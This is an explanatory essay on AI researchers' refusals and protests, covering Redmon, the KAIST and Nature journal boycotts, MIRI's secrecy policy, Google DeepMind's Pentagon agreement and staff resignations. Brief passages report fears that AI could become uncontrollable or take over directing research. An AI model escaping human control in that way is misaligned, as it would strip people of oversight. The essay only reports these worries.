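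Clark (2020), who later co-founded Anthropic, saw the episode as an example of how hard it is to control technology. In issue 201 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he compared Redmon to the hero of the novel *Fight Club*, who renounces the clubs he started and finds that they continue without him.

### Did anyone follow his example?

When the fifth version of YOLO came out, developers argued about it on Hacker News and elsewhere. Roboflow, whose benchmark many of them attacked, describes two main complaints. Developers objected that Jocher had used the name YOLOv5 without being one of the original authors or publishing a paper, and that the benchmark compared speeds unfairly. They evidently had norms about who may use a well-known name and how to test a program, and they enforced them within days. Neither main complaint was that Jocher was continuing work that YOLO's inventor had given up as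 harmful.

Redmon had been most critical of facial recognition, which he said had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", as *Code No Evil* reports. In 2021 another team adapted the fifth version of YOLO to detect faces, which is usually the first step in recognising them. Their paper, *YOLO5Face*, includes a short history of the program, in which one sentence mentions the original authors' withdrawal from the field and the release of the fourth version. The sentence gives no reason for the withdrawal, so a reader could not tell from it that Redmon had refused anything.

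Some younger researchers in the field share his doubts. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of them describe worrying that any research to improve AI would make them complicit in military violence. They trace this worry to news reports, activists and a paper by Kalluri and colleagues that connected computer-vision research with surveillance. When they raised it, more established researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same technology. The group took this to mean that their seniors thought the technology was inevitable. This is the experience of a few people, but six years after Redmon's announcement they were still being told, as he had been, to find a better use for their skills.

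Computer-vision research is commonly used for surveillance, as they feared. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) analysed more than 40,000 computer-vision papers and patents from three decades. It found that the number of papers that later contributed to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. It calls this use a "fieldwide norm" because, for almost every institution and country, most of the papers that led to any patents led to surveillance patents. "Norm" here refers to what usually happens to the research, and researchers may still disapprove of it. The increase also can't show whether Redmon had any effect, because nearly all of it came before he spoke.

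Three technology companies changed their policies on facial recognition in June 2020, four months after Redmon's announcement. IBM said it no longer sold general-purpose facial-recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. Clark does not credit Redmon for these decisions. He attributes them to the political moment and to several years of research on bias, starting with *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial systems and found harmful biases in all of them. The people who ran those tests stayed in the field and produced evidence that companies found hard to ignore, which is what Redmon's critics had wanted him to do.

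Redmon has since returned to computer vision. He co-wrote *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that interprets satellite images and other data about the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. The paper reports that the model performed better than 12 comparable models across a range of tests. The model's licence bars military use, according to the software company Voxel51. It isn't clear whether Redmon had anything to do with that condition, but it addresses his old complaint more directly than resigning did, because it applies to the people who use the model.

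By the definition used here, making a model that interprets satellite images better than competing models is capabilities research. Redmon therefore objected to what people did with computer vision, and he was willing to improve it once he trusted the users. Even if thousands of researchers had followed his example, they would have created a norm about applications, which would not restrict most capabilities research.

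### Boycotts with a definite demand

Unlike Redmon, who did not ask anyone to do anything, two groups of AI researchers each attached a specific request to a public refusal in 2018. Both requests were easier to act on than a general unease about computer vision.

The first concerned the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, which had opened an AI laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Fortune (2018) cited local news reports that the laboratory would work on AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. In early April, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that they would boycott KAIST until its president assured them that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". During the boycott, they would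 not visit KAIST, host visitors from it or take part in its research projects (Crowder, 2018).

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied that the university intended to develop such weapons. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* quotes him as saying that the laboratory would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and a system for training pilots. Toby Walsh, who organised the boycott, at first thought this left some questions unanswered. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that by 9 April the signatories had accepted the assurance and called off the boycott.

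It is hard to know what the boycott prevented, even though it appeared to succeed completely within a week. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports that KAIST denied planning any such weapons as soon as the magazine contacted it. The researchers may therefore have stopped nothing or, if the denial was false, made it embarrassing for KAIST to continue. Either way, they obtained a public promise that KAIST staff could later cite if a manager asked them to work on such a weapon.

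Neither side had to give up much in the boycott, either. Most of the signatories worked outside South Korea and could easily avoid KAIST, and its president could satisfy them without closing the laboratory or giving up its contract. Research on unmanned navigation could continue, although armed drones also need navigation. If the signatories had demanded that KAIST stop improving AI for its military partner, KAIST would have had to give up far more, and the boycott would probably not have ended in five days.

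The second group objected to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, planned to launch in January 2019 and charge readers to access. Machine-learning researchers were used to reading their field's papers for free. In 2001 the editors of one of the field's leading journals had resigned together to found a free alternative. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reports that Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, coordinated a pledge not to submit papers to the new journal, review for it or edit it. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) reports that about 3,000 people had signed by 15 May 2018, less than three weeks after the pledge appeared.

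The journal still began publishing on schedule. A journal needs far fewer than 3,000 authors a year, and it can find them among people who never signed, such as biologists and engineers who use machine learning. The SDI office also had more applicants than it needed. But the signatories kept to their existing practice. They lost little by staying away, because machine-learning researchers could go on publishing in free journals and at conferences.

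This pledge was one of the largest collective refusals in academic AI, attracting about 60 times as many people as the boycott of KAIST. It defended a norm that most of them already followed, so they could sign without changing their plans and could be fairly sure that their colleagues would approve. The pledge was meant to speed up research, not restrain it. Dietterich said that its purpose was "to lower the barriers to research progress".

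### A letter against a single paper

In June 2020 more than 1,000 researchers and others signed a letter against a paper titled *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*. The researchers who wrote the paper, at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania, claimed that their program could predict from a photograph of a face whether the person was likely to become a criminal. In a press release, the university promised 80 per cent accuracy and no racial bias. It also said that Springer would publish the paper, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*.

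The organisers called themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology. They asked the publisher to withdraw the paper, condemn the use of criminal-justice statistics to predict criminality, and promise not to publish similar studies. In Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime*, one organiser, Audrey Beard, said that no such system could be free of racial bias, because the data it relies on are racist. If the police arrest more people in one neighbourhood, for example, a program trained on arrest records will learn to associate that neighbourhood's residents with crime.

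Springer replied that it would not publish the paper, which had failed peer review, so it is unclear whether the letter changed the decision. The reply also covered only this paper, while the organisers had wanted the publisher to rule out a whole type of research. Hao writes in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* that they were targeting the publisher as well as the paper.

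The Harrisburg group attempted its study even though researchers had condemned a similar one in 2017, but that condemnation may have made reviewers more alert. Critics of such research can argue both that it is harmful and that it doesn't work, and reviewers are used to rejecting papers whose methods don't work. Someone who objects to a paper because it makes language models more capable can argue only that it is harmful. That objection becomes stronger the better the method works, but other reviewers also become more likely to recommend the paper.

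### What reviewers may object to

Reviewers already examine every submission to a leading conference, so peer review could spread a new norm much more widely than open letters, which are too slow to deal with thousands of papers a year. Most respondents to the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers favoured ethical discussion before publication, and NeurIPS introduced its new requirement the following year.

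In 2020, NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes, which did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited, although it covered theoretical papers whose authors could foresee no effect on society. Under the call for papers, NeurIPS could also reject a sound paper on ethical grounds, for instance if its methods reinforced unfair bias or were primarily meant to cause harm.

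A study of 300 of these statements sorted them by subject and by how authors described consequences, including how specific or certain the descriptions were. The subjects included privacy, jobs and the environment, as well as efficiency and robustness. Making a model more efficient is capabilities research, so an author could fill the required section by presenting a gain in capability as a benefit of the paper.

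*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements from that year's conference and compared them by subject area, country and type of institution. The collection is a good record of what authors were prepared to write, but it cannot show whether the requirement led anyone to refuse. It includes only papers that researchers chose to submit and the conference accepted, so it would miss anyone who began a statement, disliked what they were writing and abandoned the paper.

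The statements were also imperfect evidence of what authors believed. Authors knew that their reviewers might read them, so admitting a serious danger could only hurt a paper's chances. *AI Ethics Statements* recommends better incentives and clearer guidance for such requirements. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement in 2021 with a checklist that includes a question about harm to society.

Redmon had expected much more from impact sections. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2020) repeats the claim from the Twitter discussion that almost no facial-recognition research would be published if the field took them seriously. That would have meant letting reviewers reject a paper if they judged that its harms outweighed its benefits.

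The rules reviewers could use to make such a judgement mostly concern how people will use the research or how it was carried out. The primary purpose of a general method for training models more cheaply is not to cause harm, so the 2020 wording gave reviewers little basis for opposing one. In its 2025 template for authors, ICML went further and treated advancing the field as the ordinary case, which needed no explanation. Authors had to include an impact statement, but if the consequences were the familiar ones of progress in the field, they could use a stock sentence saying that the paper's goal was to advance machine learning and that none of its consequences needed highlighting.

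The organisers of a small meeting can be stricter. The AI for Peace Workshop was held at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, where Redmon gave his talk. Its organisers would not consider papers that promoted or optimised military AI, and they invited papers on whistleblowing and on the responsibility of academics who do high-risk research. But this exclusion, too, was based on how AI would be used. The organisers also excluded AI safety research unrelated to war or peace, which suggests that they mainly wanted to keep to the subject.

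A rule against capability gains would be much harder to introduce, because reviewers normally reward them. Computer vision papers typically get accepted because their systems score higher than earlier ones on a standard test. Redmon made fun of this in 2018, describing himself and his colleagues as "battling over 2-3%" of accuracy. A reviewer who marked a paper down for its higher score would reverse the usual criterion, and the author could fairly complain that nobody had announced the change.

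Reviewers could still raise the objection without a rule. Suppose that 5 per cent of a conference's reviewers thought capabilities research was wrong and that each paper had four reviewers chosen at random. If the objectors quietly declined to review such papers, the organisers would replace them and authors would never learn of the objection. If they reviewed the papers and stated their objection, about 19 per cent of the papers (1 − 0.95⁴) would receive at least one review that raised it. With 10 per cent of reviewers objecting, that would rise to 34 per cent. Most of these papers would still be accepted, since one hostile review in four seldom keeps out a strong paper. But their authors, and the other reviewers who read the comments, would learn that some of their peers disapproved.

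Organisers might respond by telling reviewers to ignore such considerations, or by not inviting the objectors again. Either response would at least reveal what the organisers expected of reviewers. The objectors would also have to be honest about their reason, because if they invented technical faults to get a paper rejected, its author would conclude only that the reviewers were incompetent.

Rejecting a paper does not keep its method secret. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) points out that AI researchers routinely put their papers in a free online archive before peer review. A conference that turned down capabilities research would therefore withhold prestige but not access to the method. A doctoral student who needs conference papers to get a job could still have a strong reason to choose another topic, but a company that wanted the method could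 download the paper.

### Results that nobody sees

A researcher who wants to keep a method from spreading has to avoid publishing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this its general policy in November 2018. Its *2018 Update* (2018) calls the policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI feared that publishing openly could help others build a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how open AI researchers should be.

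Under the policy, researchers at MIRI had to make the case for publishing a result, whereas at most institutions a researcher who feels slightly uneasy about a result has to persuade co-authors to hold it back, and loses a publication if they agree. The policy would therefore have mattered most to people with mild doubts, who might not have thought it worth starting an argument. Because everyone at the institute knew the rule, justifying publication could well have become a norm there.

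People outside MIRI could not tell whether it had anything worth withholding. Suppose an outsider thought there was a one-in-three chance that MIRI would discover something dangerous in a given year. Under the policy, MIRI would publish nothing if it made such a discovery and probably nothing if it did not. After a year of silence, the outsider would still think the chance was about one in three, so the silence could not work as a costly signal.

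Secrecy has drawbacks for the research as well. Outsiders cannot find mistakes in work they have not seen, and job applicants cannot easily judge it. MIRI's post announcing the policy also invited software engineers to join, so MIRI felt the need to explain itself to applicants. Two years later the institute reported that its new research had made limited progress and that it was looking for other approaches. Wider criticism might have revealed flaws in the approach sooner, or the research problems may have been too hard for anyone. Because the work was private, outsiders had little basis for deciding which, and they could not check whether the secrecy had kept anything dangerous from spreading.

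Other researchers could not easily imitate the policy either. The biologists' 1974 list of experiments and Breit's promise to preserve the dates of fission papers had made restraint easier to copy. A graduate student who admired MIRI's caution would have needed similar help in deciding what kinds of result to withhold and in finding a job afterwards without publications.

Some of this is possible without revealing a dangerous method. An institute could publish its criteria for withholding results, and report each year how many it had withheld and roughly what they concerned. It could also give sealed, dated copies to a trusted outsider, to establish later who had discovered what. But even a rough description can give something away. Telling competitors that an approach works may save them months of trying others, so a careful researcher can explain least about the most dangerous results.

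MIRI later turned to public objection, announcing a shift towards policy and outreach in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. A reader who welcomed the change argued that if nobody could speed up safety research enough, somebody would have to slow down capabilities research. The reader also wondered whether MIRI's staff, probably hired for their technical skill, would be good at persuading the public.

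## Google and weapons work, 2018 to 2026: a norm adopted and withdrawn

Unlike MIRI's researchers, who could decide for themselves which results to keep secret, Google employees who did not want their work used in weapons had to persuade their managers or leave. They were refusing one use of AI rather than capabilities research itself, and many were content to keep improving Google's models for other customers. Their dispute is still relevant because it shows how one norm changed inside one AI developer over eight years. Google adopted a written rule against weapons work in 2018, removed it in 2025, and in 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

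### The protest against Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. According to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Google's part in it on an internal blog. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose whom to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, said that if the company had managed this without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line". She was worried both about the contract and about what Google would come to treat as normal.

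More than 3,000 employees signed the petition against Project Maven, and some resigned, including Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin. In the Irish Independent article *‘Why I had to leave Google and fight against killer robots’*, she said she was distressed to learn that work she had done in good faith might support drone strikes. When she took her concerns to a director, the answer was "We have to do this because of shareholder value."

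Google eventually let the contract expire and published a set of AI Principles, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That year it also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract.

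The protesters objected to a named project, and Google could satisfy them by not renewing a contract. They changed what Google was willing to do, but the military found other suppliers. Palantir's Maven Smart System now helps personnel identify possible targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

### From a pledge to a weighing of benefits

Also in 2018, more than 5,000 people signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, promising to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014, signed as an organisation. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also signed, along with Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

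Signatories at Google gave up little by signing the pledge while the company itself had promised not to work on weapons. The pledge included no means of checking whether signatories kept it or of penalising those who didn't, and people could disagree about what counted as "support". Google's managers could rewrite the AI Principles whenever they chose.

Protest became riskier in 2024, when Google fired employees after staff held sit-ins in April against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Jackson (2025), in *I’ve Worked at Google for Decades. I’m Sickened by What It’s Doing*, puts the number fired at 50 and says many of them had not taken part directly. Google said it had dismissed people for disrupting its offices. In May nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter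 asking the company to end its military contracts. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that Google took no decisive action.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles, which no longer prohibited weapons or surveillance. He later told an interviewer that Google had made changes partly because the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He said working with governments also helped the company work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. In his view the principles had not really changed, because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Jackson instead says Google wanted federal contracts under President Trump.

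In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, research scientist Alexander Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. The change also made it harder for staff to object. An engineer can usually tell whether a project is a weapon, but she can't easily show that her managers have weighed its benefits wrongly.

### Alexander Turner's bet on one person

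Turner's account of his campaign in early 2026, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, is one participant's testimony and rests partly on private conversations. He writes that the campaign began when federal agents shot two people dead in January and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agents' department. In February the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it dropped the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in its existing contract. Turner expected Google to face a similar demand.

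On 26 February Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging Google to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, which took almost no courage but let everyone in the channel see that many colleagues agreed. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he noted who had left a heart and contacted them privately. Within about two days, some 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed those limits.

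Turner meant the petition only to support his main plan. He thought that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing Dean, who co-led the Gemini models, could wreck the project. He also distrusted large coalitions. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could offer a few of them retention bonuses of $15 million, and the others would no longer know who was serious.

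Whether this was a good bet depends on how many people it would have taken to stop the deal. Suppose ten people each have an 80 per cent chance of holding firm under pressure, independently of one another. A plan that needs all ten to hold firm has about an 11 per cent chance of success, while a plan that relies on only one of them has an 80 per cent chance. But if a single threat to resign is enough, and each person has only a 20 per cent chance of making one, asking all ten succeeds about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for asking one.

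Turner believed only Dean was important enough. Several senior employees had indicated they would take a stand if Dean did. In Granovetter's terms, they had a threshold of 1, and the plan depended on Dean having a threshold of 0, meaning he would act without waiting for anyone else.

Dean went further in public than any other Google executive. In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, after Turner had contacted him about it. Turner brought a 25-page proposal on military contracts to a lunch with Dean on 17 March. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred Google's AI from profiling people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member board reporting to the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule the board, but all AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Turner suggested that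 Dean head the board, but Dean did not take up the idea.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. He never learned what the two senior staff thought.

Hassabis had already explained why he distrusted such arrangements. He had once sought a semi-independent board for DeepMind, and Google refused. In the book *The Infinity Machine*, he says that a governance board would probably fail in a real crisis, and that principles written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn Google's trust and a say in its decisions. Turner answers that an insider with a say faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency. He allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though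 outsiders cannot check this.

Turner also looked for help outside Google. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, said at a conference in Paris that his association would try to poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. The poll never took place, and the association's interim director gave Turner several reasons, including that Anthropic had already said it would not give in. Dean, Hassabis and Russell do not appear to have answered Turner's essay publicly.

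### What Google signed

Senior managers had told Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not accept a contract that allowed all lawful uses. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would accept one, but he does not think it persuaded anyone. People who trusted the managers' assurance had no reason to act before the deal, and once Google had signed, it was too late to influence the terms.

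On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the number at 600, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly. News of the agreement broke almost immediately. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and he says Google never announced it internally.

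Google called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract. Managers told staff that offering commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. The agreement says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust the AI's safety settings when the government asks.

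| Text | What it rules out | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles, 2018 | Weapons meant mainly to injure people; surveillance that violates international norms | Google's managers, who could change the text |
| Pledge, 2018 | Taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons | Each signatory |
| AI Principles, 2025 | No specific use of weapons or surveillance | Google's managers, by weighing benefits against harms |
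| Turner's proposal, 2026 (not adopted) | Force without human control; profiling people not under investigation | Managers, but staff would learn if they overruled the board |
| Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Advises against two uses without forbidding them | The US government, within the law |

Google had turned down some weapons work only two months earlier. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg News, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, Google itself abstained quietly, and other companies could not tell from its withdrawal that it had refused on principle.

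That review was possible because Google knew what the contest was for. Under the classified agreement, reviewers may never learn of a use they would have rejected. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who later resigned, told the BBC that Google seems to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon uses its AI. IBTimes UK cautions that the reporting does not show that Google's models select targets independently.

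### Four people who left

Turner resigned in June, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. OpenAI's safety team approached him, but he declined, and he was unemployed when he published his essay. At the time, he knew of one other person who had left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that Mayrhofer told colleagues in a farewell note that he was concerned about Google's military ties and its retreat from environmental commitments. Kirsch left in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October.

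Others may have left without giving a reason. But four known resignations are few compared with 600 signatures, and far fewer than you would expect from researchers' survey answers about autonomous weapons.

Liguori used AI to make electricity grids more efficient, work she now calls "building the nice face of the devil". Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori wrote to her team about Project Nimbus after returning from maternity leave in August 2025. A senior manager refused her request to discuss it in a team meeting. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, by combining sick leave with holiday. This would have looked like ordinary leave to anyone who did not know her reasons.

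She came to think that employees should have refused together. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS, a newsletter that draws on her interviews with The Intercept and Democracy Now!. A strike would have interrupted the work as well as showing managers that staff objected. But it would have required far more of the 600 people who signed the petition, and their signatures do not show how many would have joined.

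Liguori had considered not returning from maternity leave, but a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons helped bring her into the campaign by putting her in touch with organisers at DeepMind. This is her own recollection, but it shows how a refusal can spread when the person explains it before leaving. Liguori stayed and organised for another year instead of resigning at once.

Her resignation also affected how freely others could speak. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred staff from criticising Google for life. Kirsch says he challenged this clause in a formal internal disclosure in September, and nothing changed. On 21 October he posted the clause online, and the BBC published an interview in which Liguori defied it. Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and dozens discussed the clause on an internal platform, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn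 Public About Risks*.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires but did not amend existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The private and public complaints concerned the same clause and came only weeks apart, so publicity is the most likely reason for the change. Google conceded little, because British law already voids terms that prevent protected whistleblowing, and the change did not affect the Pentagon agreement.

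### What Pentagon officials remembered

The Maven protest may have had its most lasting effect on Google's customer, the Pentagon. *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor*, an 18 March 2026 news report that Turner quotes, said some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after the 2018 protest. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. One former official said the Google signatures on the brief supporting Anthropic had increased the concern that the company might back out again.

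Employees had therefore given Google a reputation that outlasted its written rule. But about six weeks later, the Pentagon and Google had an agreement. At most, the protest delayed the agreement or made the officials more cautious.

The reputation could have worked against the employees, because a customer who fears that a supplier will withdraw has good reason to insist on a contract that gives the supplier no veto. Turner considers Google's restrictions weaker than OpenAI's, but nobody has shown that the memory of 2018 explains the difference.

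### Why the prohibition did not hold

AI companies faced much more government pressure in 2026 than Google had over Maven. In a January memo, the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts permitting any lawful use. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon carried out its threat to declare the company a supply chain risk. A judge later called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Turner pointed out in a memo to managers that Google also had many government contracts and faced antitrust cases.

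But government pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic held out under heavier pressure. Anthropic already had its limits in a signed contract, and its leaders wanted to keep them. A reader commenting on *Why I left Google DeepMind* credits Anthropic's legal structure, which gives independent trustees the final say. At Google, employees wanted the limits most, and the managers negotiating the contract had removed similar limits from the company's principles a year earlier.

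Competitors' deals further weakened the employees' position. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter arguing that the government was dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Employees could see from the letter that colleagues at a competitor agreed with them, but neither company's executives could learn from it what the other company would sign.

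The Pentagon soon had eight suppliers, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and a senior official said it would never again rely on just one. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. But he argues that an early refusal by a company as large as Google might have done more than remove one supplier, by leading to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, though nobody can test this now.

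The signatories of the 2018 pledge faced no penalty for staying at Google. Turner thinks they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or resign. They could reply that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons in the contract is different from supporting them. Turner answers that not knowing how the military uses their work does not excuse them. Dean did leave in August, to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

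Some of the norm survived among Google's staff after the company deleted the rule. Liguori told The Intercept that colleagues broadly supported Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagreed about military work in general. Many accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. If she is right, most still disapproved of something the contract allowed, but they had no means of stopping it.

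In May 2026, DeepMind workers seeking union recognition demanded that Google restore its old pledge and give individuals the right to refuse projects (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, 2026, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). In 2018, a right to refuse projects would have let an engineer avoid Maven and keep her job. It would protect her less now, because the Pentagon is buying access to the same general-purpose models that Google sells to other customers. An engineer who makes Gemini more capable for a hospital may also be making it more capable for the military. To avoid contributing to military use, she may have to refuse all capabilities research on Gemini.

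## Resignations over the pace of AI development, 2023 to 2026

O'Callahan, an engineer who wanted to stop making Gemini more capable, left Google because he found it "practically impossible" to move to a project there that would not speed up AI, according to Financial Express. His case is unusual because most people who have publicly quit frontier companies over the danger from AI worked on safety, so their departures took nobody away from capabilities research.

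### What the leavers gave up

The best-known departures began in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg recalls that Hinton put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. The table sorts ten people by the work they gave up and when they publicly explained why. It omits those who quit over military contracts, such as Turner, because they objected to a customer rather than to the pace of AI development.

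| Person | Company and date of leaving | Work given up | When the reason became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Research on neural networks | On leaving |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance and safety | Within weeks |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety | On leaving |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy advice | On leaving |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | Safety | About two months later |
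| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety | On leaving |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, summer 2026 | Safety | 14 September 2026 |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Safety | Three weeks later |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining | On leaving |
| Robert O'Callahan | Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Chips that make AI faster and cheaper | On leaving |

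Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. When he left, he complained in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Colleagues who trained models could not copy him exactly, because they had no safety project to abandon. They could also have read his post as a complaint about how OpenAI treated his team, and so seen no need to reconsider their own work.

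A safety researcher who leaves may slow safety research, though some continue it elsewhere. Leike soon took a similar job at Anthropic. Engels joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reports that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He therefore withheld his labour from three frontier companies, although his work was on safety.

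At OpenAI, one departure did contribute to another. Brundage, who had advised the company on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence, wrote that he could be "more effective externally". Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards. Her reasons included his departure and the disbanding of their team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. She might have left because of the team alone, but her own account is better evidence of her motives than the timing of the departures.

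Sharma worked on safeguards at Anthropic. In his resignation letter, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. He didn't persuade Anthropic to make stricter commitments. The same month, the company dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks from its models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

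### Coxon gives up pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In later stages, it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Better pretraining makes a model better at almost everything, so Coxon was doing capabilities research by almost any definition.

He started at OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) relays what he told New York Magazine. At first the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave questions of philosophy and strategy to others. Shortly before he resigned, he considered what the next models would probably be able to do. He realised that he might be afraid of the one his colleagues were about to train, and would certainly be afraid of the one after it. He feared that AI systems would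 begin to supply the ideas that researchers still have to give them, and that people would therefore stop directing the research.

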